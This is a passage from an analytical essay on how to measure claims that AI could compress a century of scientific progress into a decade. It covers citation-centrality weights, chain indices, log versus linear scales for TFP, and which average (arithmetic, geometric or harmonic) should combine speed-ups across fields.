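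None of these measures gives a field full credit for helping other fields. A defender of mathematics might say that its real value lies in the physics, computing and engineering that use it. Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, offer a way to put a number on this. In their model, researchers in each sector build on knowledge from every sector, and the pattern of citations shows how much they draw on each. A sector is central if other central sectors cite it a lot:

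centrality of a sector = sum, over all sectors, of (the citing sector's centrality × the share of its citations that go to this sector)

The sum includes the field's citations to itself, and all the centralities add up to one. Suppose there are only two fields, mathematics and biomedicine. Biomedical researchers direct 20% of their citations to mathematics and the rest to their own field, while mathematicians direct 5% of theirs to biomedicine. Mathematics then has a centrality of 80%, because 0.95 × 80% + 0.20 × 20% = 80%. The number of papers in each field makes no difference, since the formula uses only shares of citations. If mathematics speeds up by a factor of 50 and biomedicine by a factor of 2, weighting them by centrality gives an overall speed-up of 40.4.

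Liu and Ma prove that, in their model, dividing researchers between sectors in proportion to centrality maximises long-run growth. But people also want benefits soon, so the best division for their welfare lies between centrality and each sector's direct value to consumers. The exact balance depends on how much society discounts the future and how fast knowledge spreads. Liu and Ma use a discount rate of 5% a year and estimate that the effect of older knowledge on new inventions halves about every four years.

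To apply their formula to the two fields, suppose that 10% of consumers' direct benefits come from mathematics and 90% from biomedicine. A planner who cared only about immediate benefits would give mathematics a weight of 10%, for an overall speed-up of 6.8. With Liu and Ma's settings, the weight is about 42% and the speed-up is 22.2. A planner who cared only about long-run growth would use the full 80%. Whether the claim succeeds therefore depends on the planner's patience, since the facts about the two fields are the same in all three cases.

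Liu and Ma studied more than 36 million patents and found that a sector in the United States produced more patents after patenting rose in the sectors it cites, but not after patenting rose in the sectors that cite it. The pattern held when they used changes in R&D taxes to isolate increases in patenting that didn't come from a shared boom. So citations seem to track a real flow of knowledge, though Liu and Ma acknowledge that this flow is inherently hard to measure. Medical science, computing and semiconductors were among the most central of the 131 classes of technology, so medicine might deserve more than the 20% that the invented weights give biomedicine.

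Their results also suggest that spending may be a better guide to value than the example of accelerators implies. In the United States, sectors that should receive more R&D money according to the model do receive more on average. The match is far from perfect, and estimates of the resulting loss vary. The June 2024 draft estimates that moving to the best allocation would bring a gain of about 8% of consumption. Another version of Liu and Ma's paper estimates that the United States would gain more than 19.6% just from becoming as efficient as Japan.

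Using centrality as a weight in an index of progress goes beyond what Liu and Ma propose, and it can count the same benefit twice. If new mathematics helps biologists, the benefit will eventually show up as faster progress in biology, which the index already counts. Giving mathematics extra weight for that help counts it again. If biology doesn't speed up, the extra weight gives mathematics credit for help that never arrived. *Innovation network* (Kerr, 2016) found that advances in one technology often enrich neighbouring fields but rarely reach distant ones, so a breakthrough in pure mathematics may do little for hospitals.

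Centrality also changes a lot over time. Chen, Liu and Ma (2025), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, extended the network to include scientific fields as well as patents. In 1960 the most central field was radiochemistry, followed by nuclear physics and atomic physics. In 2000 it was research on the World Wide Web, and in 2020 machine learning. An index with weights from 1960 would weight nuclear research heavily, while one with weights from 2020 would favor computing, where AI has probably had some of its largest effects. Whoever builds the index has to choose a year for the weights as well as a weighting scheme.

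### Fixed and updated weights

Government statisticians face the same choice when they measure economic growth. Real gross domestic product (GDP) combines the quantities of everything a country produces, and the weights come from prices. Until 1996, American statisticians valued each year's output at the prices of a single base year, which made real GDP a fixed-weight index. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated American growth in 1998 using the prices of four different years. (NIPA stands for the national income and product accounts.)

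| Year of the prices | Growth of real GDP in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Every row describes the same economy in the same year. The rows differ mostly because of computers, whose output was growing very fast while the price of computing power was falling sharply. At 1970 prices, the computing power in an ordinary 1998 office would have been very expensive, so growth in computers far outweighed growth in everything else. More generally, the goods whose output grows fastest tend to become relatively cheap, and old prices give them the large weights they had when they were expensive.

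In the San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (2002), Charles Jones describes an economy that makes only computers and oranges. Consumers always spend half their income on each. Computer output grows by 10% a year, and orange output doesn't grow. Measured at first-year prices, total output grows by 5% in the first year. But computers make up a larger part of the total each year, so growth reaches about 9.2% after 25 years and keeps approaching 10%. Oranges come to count for very little in the index, although consumers still spend half their income on them.

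Economists had met this problem decades earlier in Soviet statistics. Soviet officials valued output at the unchanged prices of 1926/27, and by their figures national income rose more than eightfold between 1928 and 1950. In *A Dollar Index of Soviet Machinery Output, 1927–28 to 1937*, Gerschenkron and Erlich (1951) valued Soviet machinery in dollars instead. Economists now use "Gerschenkron effect" to mean that measured growth depends on which year's or country's prices supply the weights. Early prices put a growth figure towards the top of the range that different prices would give, but they don't make it false.

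One response is to move the base year forward from time to time, as American statisticians used to do every five years. This improves the figures for recent growth but worsens those for earlier years. It also makes revisions predictable. Moving from 1990 to 1995 prices would have cut the growth rate for 1998 by two percentage points, without any new information about output.

Since 1996, the United States has used a chain index. For each pair of neighbouring periods, statisticians calculate growth once with the earlier prices and once with the later ones. They then combine the two results:

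chain growth factor = √(growth factor at earlier prices × growth factor at later prices)

A growth factor of 1.05 means growth of 5%. Multiplying the factors for successive periods gives the level of real GDP. In the economy of computers and oranges, the chain index grows at a steady rate of about 5%, because each good always accounts for half of spending. The growth rate no longer depends on an arbitrary base year.

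The drawback of this improvement is that the parts no longer sum to the whole. Whelan gives an example from 1996 to 1998, when real GDP grew by 3.8% a year. Subtracting the real output of computers from real GDP gives growth of only 2.1% for the rest of the economy, which is too low because the subtraction isn't valid with a chain index. Jones, writing for the San Francisco Fed, points out that real investment in equipment and software could one day exceed real GDP, even though it is a part of GDP. Likewise, nobody could divide the total level of a chain index of scientific knowledge neatly into a part for mathematics and a part for medicine.

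Updating the weights would also change a compression claim, but it is harder to predict in which direction. Suppose the speed-ups in the five-field example stay constant for ten years while research spending shifts toward the more successful fields. By the tenth year, mathematics receives 10% of the money, computer science 30%, materials science 15%, biomedicine 38% and particle physics 7%. First-year weights give 58 baseline years of progress over the decade, and tenth-year weights give 126. If the weights move evenly from the first set to the second, updating them every year gives about 92.

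Spending could just as easily move the other way. If AI makes proofs and programs much less expensive to produce, mathematics might fall to 1% of spending and computer science to 9%, with biomedicine rising to 60% and the other two fields unchanged. Tenth-year weights would then give 46 baseline years, and updating the weights every year would give about 52. Old weights favour the fast fields in this case, as they do in GDP, but they favour the slow fields when money follows success. Centrality may behave more like spending that follows success, since Chen and colleagues found that a field tends to become more central after a breakthrough.

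### What could play the part of prices?

The chain index works for GDP because there are new prices in every period. A price shows how much of other things a buyer will give up for one more unit of a good, so it puts computers and oranges on the same scale. It also usually falls when a good becomes plentiful. Science has no measure with both of these properties for all of its fields. The cost of an experiment is the price of doing research, not of what the research finds. Licence fees and the market values of patents come closer, but only for discoveries that somebody can own and sell.

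Another possibility is to ask scientists. In their 2018 survey comparing discoveries from different decades, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen showed researchers pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and asked which was more important. This method relies on the judgment of people who know the work instead of on counts of papers or citations.

In the survey, physicists, chemists and life scientists each compared discoveries only within their own field, so the results can't be used to compare the value of discoveries across fields. If every discovery in physics were worth ten times as much, while the value of discoveries in chemistry and medicine stayed the same, the survey answers could remain unchanged. The survey also covered only the three science prizes, which leaves out mathematics and computer science as fields. Even within a field, we can't infer from a discovery winning 60% of its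 comparisons how many times more valuable it is than the ones it beats.

A different survey could ask people to compare discoveries across fields, for example by asking how many years of normal progress in mathematics they would give up for one year of normal progress in medicine. Few people know enough about both to give an informed answer, and their answers would partly reflect what they want from science. Suppose a panel of patients gives mathematics a weight of 1% and a panel of mathematicians gives it 15%, while both divide the rest in proportion to the spending weights. The overall speed-up is 5.3 with the patients' weights and 11.7 with the mathematicians' weights.

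## Should progress be counted in percentages or in amounts added?

An index of a single field needs no weights, but that field's progress can still be counted in two ways, as amounts added or as percentages. Suppose that wheat yields rose from 2,500 to 3,000 kilograms per hectare over the last decade, and that they rise from 3,000 to 5,500 over this one. The gain grew from 500 kilograms per hectare to 2,500, so in amounts added, progress has become 5 times faster. In percentages, yields rose by 20% and then by 83%. At 20% a decade, an 83% rise would take about 33 years instead of 10, so by this count progress has become only 3.3 times faster.

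The count in kilograms uses a linear scale, and the count in percentages uses a log scale. Each scale has its own formula for converting a gain into baseline years:

linear scale: years of progress = (new level − old level) ÷ amount added in a baseline year

log scale: years of progress = ln(new level ÷ old level) ÷ ln(1 + baseline growth rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so two doublings count as twice as much progress as one. The speed-ups in the five-field example all take some scale for granted. (Whether to average logarithms across different fields is a separate choice.)

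For small gains, it hardly matters whether progress is counted in percentages or in amounts added. If a technology normally improves by 1.25% a year and improves by 12.5% this year, the speed-up is tenfold counted in amounts added and about 9.5-fold counted in percentages. But compression claims are about very large gains, for which the two speed-ups can differ by a factor of more than 20.

### A fiftyfold rise in ten years

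The prediction of more than three hundred years of progress in a decade, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a log scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse count a century of progress as a hundred years of TFP growth at their baseline rate, which comes from a standard model in growth economics:

growth rate of TFP = constant × (research effort)^0.75 ÷ (TFP)^2.4

The power of 0.75 means that doubling research effort raises the growth rate by only 68%, partly because researchers duplicate each other's work. The power of 2.4 means that each doubling of TFP cuts the growth rate to about a fifth unless research effort increases, because people find the easy ideas first. If the number of researchers keeps growing at about its past rate of 4% a year, the two effects balance when TFP grows by 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4).

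In the cautious scenario, research effort grows fivefold every year for ten years, or about ten-million-fold in total, which produces the fiftyfold rise in TFP. The log formula then gives the figure of 315 years:

ln 50 ÷ ln 1.0125 = 3.912 ÷ 0.01242 ≈ 315 years

To measure progress on a linear scale, we need to know how much TFP gained in a typical past year. Suppose that TFP also grew by 1.25% a year over the last century, so that it rose 3.46-fold. If today's level is 1, the level a century ago was 0.289, and the century added 0.711. A fiftyfold rise from today's level would add 49, or about 69 times as much. The decade that brings 315 years of progress on a log scale therefore brings about 69 centuries of progress on a linear one.

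With a smaller rise, the choice of scale can decide whether a claim holds. If TFP rose from 1 to 1.711 in a decade, matching the last century's gain of 0.711, that would be a century of progress on a linear scale but about 43 years of progress on a log scale (ln 1.711 ÷ ln 1.0125).

| Rise in TFP over ten years | Average growth per year | Years of progress, log scale | Years of progress, linear scale |
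|---|---|---|---|
| 1.71-fold | 5.5% | 43 | 100 |
| 3.46-fold | 13.2% | 100 | 346 |
| 50-fold | 47.9% | 315 | about 6,900 |

The linear scale gives more years in every row because its unit is the average yearly gain over a century in which TFP was mostly much lower than it is now, so 1.25% growth added less. If the unit is the amount that 1.25% growth would add this year, the fiftyfold rise is worth 3,920 years instead of 6,900. When a series grows by a constant percentage, no single amount is typical of a whole century, which is a good reason to measure it in percentages. This reason applies to technology only if technology has grown that way.

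### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists have argued about whether to measure progress in percentages or amounts added mainly in response to Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity is falling sharply. They define research productivity as a technology's percentage growth divided by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by a scientist's wage. Under this definition, a team of constant size that adds the same amount every year becomes less productive, because that amount is a shrinking percentage of the total.

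Clancy, reviewing the dispute for the OECD, gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed at roughly the same level and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Because yields climbed from around 100 bushels per acre to around 150, that annual gain shrank from 1.5% of the yield to 1%. Research productivity therefore fell by a third if progress is counted in percentages, but didn't change if it is counted in bushels added.

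The gap is far larger for computer chips. Equitable Growth pointed out that chip density has doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, a more than 30-million-fold increase. The next doubling will add more than 30 million times as much density as a doubling did then, but will take about 18 times as many researchers. The percentage gain per researcher has fallen to an eighteenth of what it was, while the amount added per researcher has risen almost two-million-fold.

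Jason Crawford, in the essay *Draft for comment*, compares the definition of research productivity to a strange way of judging a sales team. In his example, five salespeople each sell $1 million a year at a company that doubles in size every year. A year later, ten salespeople each sell $1 million, and the company is still doubling. Dividing the company's growth rate by the number of salespeople would suggest that each had become half as productive.

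Crawford nevertheless defends Bloom and colleagues' definition, because they were testing an influential 1990 model by the economist Paul Romer, in which a fixed number of researchers produces constant percentage growth. Romer chose that form partly because it made the mathematics easier, and wrote that unlimited growth "is more like an assumption than a result of the model". Bloom and colleagues' data contradict that assumption, and they acknowledged that a more accurate title for their paper would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

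Some of their evidence doesn't depend on the log scale. In medicine, they counted years of life saved per clinical trial or research article, and Clancy reports that saving a year of life has taken more and more research. A year of life is an amount, so switching to a linear scale wouldn't remove this trend.

Other criticisms are not about the scale. Guzey and Rischel, whose argument Clancy summarises, say that technology advances mostly through new kinds of invention, as when cars replaced horses, so a decline within each kind may not matter much. The medical figures partly avoid this problem, since years of life saved include the benefits of new kinds of treatment. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, raise an objection that would apply on either scale. They object to dividing a year's growth by the same year's number of researchers, because research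 adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many later years and gradually loses its value.

There are also arguments for percentages. The Roots of Progress says that a 1% increase in GDP is more meaningful than a $200 billion increase, and explains why an economy might grow by a constant percentage. If an economy invests 10% of its resources each year and gets back 1.3 units for every unit invested, it grows by 3% a year, whatever its size. Growth stays at 3% only if the return stays at 1.3 as the economy grows, and whether it does is much the same question as whether ideas are getting harder to find.

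The other argument for a log scale is that it can reflect how much people gain from progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* column otherwise doubts the log scale, but accepts that innovations now do less for people's well-being because people are much richer. An extra $1,000 a year matters more to someone who earns $10,000 than to someone who earns $100,000. If each doubling of income adds about the same amount to well-being, a log scale measures how much better off people are, even if researchers produce technology in steady amounts.

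### Has technology grown in a straight line?

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that TFP has grown by roughly constant amounts. One test uses American data from 1947 to 1983 to forecast TFP up to 2019, assuming either constant percentage growth or a constant amount added each year. The constant-percentage forecast ends up far too high, while the constant-amount forecast stays close to actual TFP. With TFP set to 1 in 1947, it rose by about 0.0245 each year, which was growth of almost 2.5% at the start but only about 1% sixty years later. The slowdown that has puzzled economists may therefore only reflect their expectation of a constant percentage.

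Philippon then repeated the comparison for 23 countries with data going back to 1890. The straight-line forecasts were better for every country, and the percentage forecasts had ten-year errors that were 30% to 60% larger.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested the idea more formally. They started with a 90% probability that the percentage model described American TFP better than the additive model, then updated it with each year's data. The evidence was inconclusive until the 1960s, but by 2022, when the data end, the probability of the additive model was close to 100%. The method compares only these two models, so the result doesn't prove that TFP follows a perfectly straight line. Jones and colleagues say they couldn't reject a model with a slight upward curve.

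If the straight line is right, it greatly changes the value of the fiftyfold decade. If the trend has continued, American TFP now stands at about 2.94 and still gains 0.0245 a year. A fiftyfold rise would then add about 144, which would take nearly 5,900 years at that rate.

However, ideas could still be getting harder to find under the additive model. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate from Bloom and colleagues that the effective number of researchers has grown about twentyfold since 1930. If TFP still grows by the same amount each year, each researcher now adds about a twentieth as much. On a linear scale, research productivity still falls for the whole economy, although it rises for chips.

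A more basic difficulty is that economists can write technology into their equations in more than one way. TFP multiplies the combined output of workers and machines. In an equally standard form, technology makes only the workers more productive. If 30% of income goes to the owners of capital, a fiftyfold rise in TFP is equivalent to a 267-fold rise in this second measure. On a linear scale, the rise is worth 69 past centuries when measured by TFP and 321 when measured by the second form. On a log scale, it's worth 315 years either way, because the change of form raises past and future growth in the same proportion.

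Philippon discusses this problem and tests several measures. Two of them followed a straight line about equally closely: TFP including the gains from better education, and the workers-only measure excluding those gains. There was no clear statistical reason to prefer one to the other. The data may therefore favour a linear scale without showing which quantity to measure on it.

The linear trend also changes slope over longer periods. In the American data, the yearly gain increased around 1930, as factories and homes adopted electricity on a large scale. Using British income per person for earlier centuries, Philippon finds other increases between 1650 and 1700 and around 1830. A linear baseline therefore holds only within an era, and the past century of American growth includes parts of two. Past steadiness is also weak evidence against an acceleration from AI, since AI might start a new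 era as electricity did. Philippon doubts that services could grow exponentially "short of a true AI revolution", but many compression claims predict such a revolution.

Percentage growth isn't steady over long periods either. *Draft for comment* quotes a calculation by Romer that starts from an income of $40,000 per person in 2000 and works backwards at 2% growth a year. At that rate, the average person in the year 1000 would have lived on a hundredth of a cent a year. Crawford summarizes growth as faster than exponential over thousands of years, exponential over about the last 150, and perhaps linear over the last 50. So "three hundred years of progress" at 1.25% a year means three hundred years at a modern pace, not the progress actually made since the early eighteenth century.

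### Ceilings, missing units and rankings

TFP can keep rising, but many measures of scientific progress have a ceiling, such as the share of a fixed list of problems that researchers have solved. For example, mathematicians might raise the share they have solved from 10% to 20% over ten years, and then to 60% in the following year. On a linear scale, the last year's gain of 40 percentage points is worth 40 years of progress at the earlier rate of one point a year. On a log scale, it is worth about 16 years, because the solved share tripled after taking ten years to double. But it would be just as reasonable to track the unsolved share, which fell from 90% to 80% in the first ten years and then halved to 40%. On a log scale, that halving is worth about 59 years.

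All three figures describe the same 200 solutions. On two of the scales, the list also limits how much progress anyone can report. When 20% of the problems are solved, only 80 baseline years remain on the linear scale, so even solving the rest of the list overnight would not count as a century of progress. With the log scale for the solved share, the limit is about 23 years. The log scale for the unsolved share has no limit, and solving the last problem would count as infinite progress.

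Medicine has similar ceilings. Doctors can't save more years of life from a disease than it takes, so the amounts added must shrink as they approach a complete cure. Percentage gains depend on where the count starts. If a treatment gives 65-year-olds four more years to live, their remaining life expectancy might rise from 20 years to 24, a gain of 20%. Counted from birth, the same four years raise their expected age at death from 85 to 89, a gain of less than 5%.

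Proofs have no natural unit. A mathematician can publish one long theorem or split it into ten lemmas, and a shorter proof of the same theorem is usually better, so the number of theorems or pages is a poor measure of progress. A percentage gain would also depend on whether the count of existing theorems began with Euclid or in 1900. Even chips, which seem easy to measure, have several qualities that matter. Clancy mentions that much chip research now aims to reduce energy use, which a transistor count doesn't measure. Clancy also thinks it is unclear how anyone would begin to count ideas.

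Without a unit, experts may still be able to rank a field's levels. A measure that gives only an order is called ordinal, and it can't be used to calculate a rate of progress. Suppose experts agree that mathematics was more advanced in 2025 than in 2024, and more advanced again in 2026, but can't say by how much. Labeling the three levels 1, 2 and 3 would make progress steady. Labeling them 1, 2 and 10 would make progress eight times faster in the second year, while 1, 9 and 10 would make it slow to an eighth of its earlier pace. All three sets of labels fit the experts' ranking. Taking logarithms doesn't help, because the labels themselves are arbitrary.

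To build a linear scale, experts would have to compare gains as well as levels, judging, for example, whether mathematics advanced more between 2025 and 2026 than in the year before. If their answers were consistent across many pairs of periods, they could in principle define equal steps. The survey that asked scientists to choose between Nobel-winning discoveries comes closest to this. According to Clancy, it gives no clear evidence that scientists prefer discoveries from more recent decades to those of the 1940s. But the survey compared individual discoveries, and a field's gain over a decade also depends on how many discoveries there were and how much they overlapped.

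### The last century or the next one

"A century of progress" can mean the progress made in the last century or the progress the next century would otherwise bring. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the first meaning in their thought experiment about 1925, and the second when they imagine a decade that brings the developments people would expect by 2125 if progress continued at "roughly the same rate". If that means the same percentage rate, the next century adds much more than the last. At 1.25% a year, with today's level set to 1, TFP would gain 2.46 over the next hundred years, compared with 0.711 over the last hundred. A decade that added as much as the last century did would therefore bring forward only the first 43 years of the next century's progress.

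To compare a decade's progress with the last century's, we have to decide what counts as an equal gain, because the two periods start from different levels. A comparison with the next century can avoid this, because we can ask in what year the field would have reached its new level without the acceleration. If wheat yields reach 5,500 kilograms in 2035 and would otherwise have reached that level in 2085, breeders have got there fifty years early, whether we plot yields in kilograms or on a logarithmic scale. Even a measure that only ranked levels would be enough, provided that experts could recognise when two levels were equal.

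The disagreement about scales then becomes a disagreement about forecasts. Suppose that TFP doubles in the next ten years. If it would otherwise have grown by 1.25% a year, doubling would have taken 56 years, and the claim of a century of progress in a decade would be false. If it would otherwise have followed Philippon's straight line, doubling would have taken about 120 years, and the claim would be true. More evidence on how TFP grows could help settle which forecast is right, whereas no evidence could show that a percentage is the correct unit of progress.

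The drawback is that nobody will ever observe the path without the acceleration. Economists can extend a trend in TFP, though a forecast for 2125 is very uncertain. Mathematics has no comparable trend, and hardly anyone could say which theorems people would have proved by 2125 without AI. A comparison with the last century doesn't require a forecast, because its achievements are on record, but it does require judging how much the mathematics of 1925 to 2025 added compared with that of a single later decade.

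## What kind of average should combine fast and slow fields?

Every overall speed-up calculated so far for the five invented fields used the arithmetic mean. With speed-ups of 50, 20, 5, 2 and 1 and equal weights, it comes to 15.6, well above the tenfold claim. The arithmetic mean belongs to a family called the power means, which share one formula:

power mean = (w₁ × s₁^p + w₂ × s₂^p + … + wₙ × sₙ^p)^(1/p)

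Each s is a field's speed-up, each w is its weight, and p is a number the builder of the index chooses. The lower p is, the more influence the slow fields have. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. Setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which with equal weights is the number of fields divided by the sum of 1/s. The formula is undefined at 0, but as p gets close to 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which with equal weights is the fifth root of the product of the five speed-ups. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the smallest speed-up.

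| Average | p | Overall speed-up | Tenfold or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 15.6 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 6.3 | No |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 2.8 | No |
| Minimum | −∞ | 1 | No |

With equal weights, the claim holds only if p is above about 0.45. Other weights would move that threshold. If all five fields had sped up tenfold, all of these averages would be 10, so the choice between them wouldn't matter.

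### What each average measures

The arithmetic mean gives the baseline years of progress made per field. In ten years the five fields make 780 baseline years of progress in total, or 156 per field.

The harmonic mean gives the speed-up of a fixed programme of work whose parts must be done in sequence. Suppose such a programme needs 20 baseline years of work in each of five fields, or 100 in all. The mathematics takes 0.4 years, the computer science 1, the materials science 4, the biomedicine 10 and the particle physics 20. The whole programme then takes 35.4 years instead of 100, a speed-up of 2.8. Even if the mathematics took no time, the programme would take 35 years.

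Single research projects often look like this. Hebenstreit and colleagues calculated the speed-up of an imaginary three-year biomedical project with a formula equivalent to a weighted harmonic mean. In their most optimistic scenario, the project ran ten times faster. The arithmetic mean of the same scenario's speed-up factors, weighted by months, is 73. A 73-fold speed-up would finish the project in about two weeks, but the biological waiting alone takes three months.

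Work in different fields mostly proceeds in parallel rather than one field after another. If every field has a century of work to do and all start together, mathematics finishes in 2 years, computer science in 5, materials science in 20, biomedicine in 50 and particle physics in 100. The minimum rate of progress across fields determines when the last one finishes. If "a century of progress" means a century in every field, it takes the full 100 years.

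The geometric mean is harder to interpret, because its value of 6.3 doesn't correspond to any amount of work or length of time. It treats equal percentage changes in speed-up equally, so doubling any one field's speed-up raises the mean by about 15%, whether the field goes from 1 to 2 or from 50 to 100. This makes it a reasonable description of a typical field when speed-ups differ by large factors.

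### The lesson from computer benchmarks

Computer engineers have argued about the same choice since the 1980s. They time a computer on a set of programs, called benchmarks, and many people want a single number for its speed. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, compared three computers on two programs, each needing 100 million arithmetic operations. The speeds in the table are in millions of operations per second.

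| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for program 1 | 1 second | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Time for program 2 | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Total time | 1,001 seconds | 110 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Arithmetic mean of speeds | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean of speeds | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean of speeds | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Computer 1 takes 25 times as long as Computer 3 to finish the two programs, yet it is ten times as fast by the arithmetic mean. Only the harmonic mean is consistent with the total times, because it equals total operations divided by total time.

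Two years earlier, Fleming and Wallace had recommended the geometric mean in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986). Engineers often report a computer's speed as a ratio to a reference machine's speed, much as a field speed-up is a ratio to a baseline. If they average these ratios with the arithmetic mean, which computer ranks as faster can depend on the reference machine. Computer 3 runs the two programs at 0.5 and 5 times the speed of Computer 2, an average of 2.75. Computer 2 runs them at 2 and 0.2 times the speed of Computer 3, an average of 1.1, so each computer appears faster than the other. The geometric means are 1.58 and 0.63. These are reciprocals, so Computer 3 is ahead whichever machine is the reference.

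Smith replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because it isn't proportional to any actual running time. In one of Fleming and Wallace's own examples, processor X takes 20 units of time on one program and 40 on another, while processor Y takes 10 and 80. If the first program has a weight of 60% and the second 40%, the average time is 28 for X and 38 for Y, so Y is slower. The weighted geometric means are 26.4 and 23.0, which would make Y faster.

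To fix this, Smith proposed adding up the times first, then dividing by the reference machine's total. The levels of scientific fields can't be added up because they have different units, such as kilograms of wheat and years of life. But time is a common unit across fields, so one could list results in each field and work out how long it takes to achieve them all. The answer would depend on whether the fields work one after another or at the same time.

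This argument for the harmonic mean assumes a fixed amount of work. A compression claim usually fixes the time instead, and concerns how much the fields produce if they all work throughout, say, a decade. If Computer 1 ran each program repeatedly for an hour, it would average 50.1 million operations per second, which is the arithmetic mean that Smith considered useless for predicting performance. So the arithmetic mean is correct when fields get equal time, and the harmonic mean is correct when they have equal amounts of work to do one after another.

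The arithmetic mean may still be the wrong measure of what people want. Somebody who needs both programs finished gains nothing from thousands of extra runs of the fast one. A patient waiting for a new drug may have little use for five centuries of progress in mathematics, unless some of it speeds up the drug's development.

The same paper by Smith also shows why engineers could ignore the issue for so long. If one program runs at a speed of 1 and the other at 2, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are 1.5, 1.41 and 1.33. If the second program runs at 1,000, they are 500.5, 31.6 and 2.0. The differences between the means became large when new designs made some programs far faster than others, and AI seems to be doing the same to scientific fields.

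Engineers haven't fully settled which mean to use. Licea-Kane's *Weighted Geometric Mean Selected for SPECviewperf Composite Numbers* reports that the group in charge of a graphics benchmark adopted the weighted geometric mean in 1995. Fourteen years after Smith's paper, John wrote in *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance* that researchers still seemed unclear about which mean to use. Inria's *How to benchmark* (2026) treats using the geometric mean for ratios as rather obvious advice, but the textbook supplement *Choosing the Right Mean* warns that the geometric mean can't predict how long a set of programs will take to run.

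In *Summarizing performance is no mean feat*, Mashey (2005) tried to end a "war of means" by distinguishing between analyzing a workload and comparing relative performance. An engineer who knows what a customer will run can add up the running times. An engineer with only a sample of programs has no meaningful total and may only want the typical ratio between two machines' performance. For science, the second approach would treat the five fields as a sample and report that a typical field has sped up about sixfold. That is useful to know, but it is different from claiming that science has made a century of progress.

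### Quantities in unrelated units

Environmental statisticians have a similar problem with units. In *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, Welsch gives an example from the Netherlands, where sulphur dioxide pollution fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare between 1980 and 1985, while phosphorus pollution rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The arithmetic mean fell from 258 to 255, so pollution seems to have decreased. But measured as the amount of nitrogen that would do the same damage, which is ten times as much, the phosphorus figures become 3,060 and 3,100, and the mean rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls by about 1.8% in both cases.

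A theorem in *Meaningful environmental indices* (Ebert and Welsch, 2004) shows that if changes of units must never alter how an index ranks situations, the only possible rankings are those given by a weighted geometric mean. The theorem assumes that every quantity is positive and has a natural zero, so that a change of units only multiplies it by a constant, and that the units of each quantity can change independently. It also assumes that the index ranks situations without sudden jumps, and that an increase in any one quantity always moves the ranking in the same direction.

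The theorem doesn't determine the weights. It also rules out far fewer formulas when all the quantities share one unit and can only change scale together. Every power mean then gives a stable ranking, and so do many other formulas. If the trade-off between any two quantities must also be independent of the rest, only the power means remain, according to Welsch's survey of the results, and the choice among them is still open.

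The theorem does not favour the geometric mean for science, because it assumes independent units and speed-ups have no units. Wheat yields and life expectancy are measured in unrelated units, but a breeder who switches from kilograms to tonnes still has the same speed-up. Units alone therefore give no reason to prefer one power mean to another.

The baselines can still change independently, and they are very uncertain, especially in mathematics. Suppose two forecasters disagree about mathematics and biomedicine, and we then discover that the baseline for mathematics should have been four times as high.

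| | Mathematics | Biomedicine | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast, old baseline | 40 | 2 | 21 | 8.9 |
| Second forecast, old baseline | 20 | 10 | 15 | 14.1 |
| First forecast, new baseline | 10 | 2 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Second forecast, new baseline | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 7.1 |

With the arithmetic mean, the first forecast has more progress under the old baseline and the second has more under the new one. With the geometric mean, the second has more under both baselines, by the same factor of 1.58. Rankings that don't depend on the baselines therefore require the geometric mean, for the reason Ebert and Welsch give.

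But unlike units, some baselines are more accurate than others. Kilograms and tonnes are equally correct, whereas one baseline for mathematics may be closer than another to the rate at which mathematicians would have advanced. If the old baseline was wrong, it may be right to change a ranking based on it.

The table also keeps the weights equal when they should have changed. If mathematicians normally advance four times as fast as we thought, each baseline year of mathematics contains four times as much mathematics and should count for four times as much. Changing the weights from 50% each to 80% for mathematics and 20% for biomedicine gives arithmetic means of 8.4 and 6, so the first forecast is ahead again by the same factor of 1.4 as at the start. Welsch makes the same point about pollutants, arguing that an arithmetic index is stable if there is a known rate for converting one quantity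 into another. The case for the geometric mean is strongest when there is no such rate, which is usual in science.

Even then, the geometric mean preserves only the ranking of the forecasts. Its value for the second forecast falls from 14.1 to 7.1 when the baseline changes, so that forecast no longer meets the tenfold claim. A compression claim requires the average to reach a particular number, and no choice of average can make its value independent of the baselines.

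### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990, switched from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean in 2010. It combines a country's health, education and income. Before averaging them, UNDP converts each to a scale from 0 to 1, using the logarithm of income so that extra money counts for less in richer countries.

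UNDP's *Human Development Report 2010* explained that the arithmetic mean had allowed perfect substitution, so an equal rise in one component could offset a fall in another, however low the second had fallen. UNDP said the geometric mean would show how "well rounded" a country's performance was, and thought it more suitable for things that are hard to compare. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, list similar advantages, including that it penalises inequality between the components.

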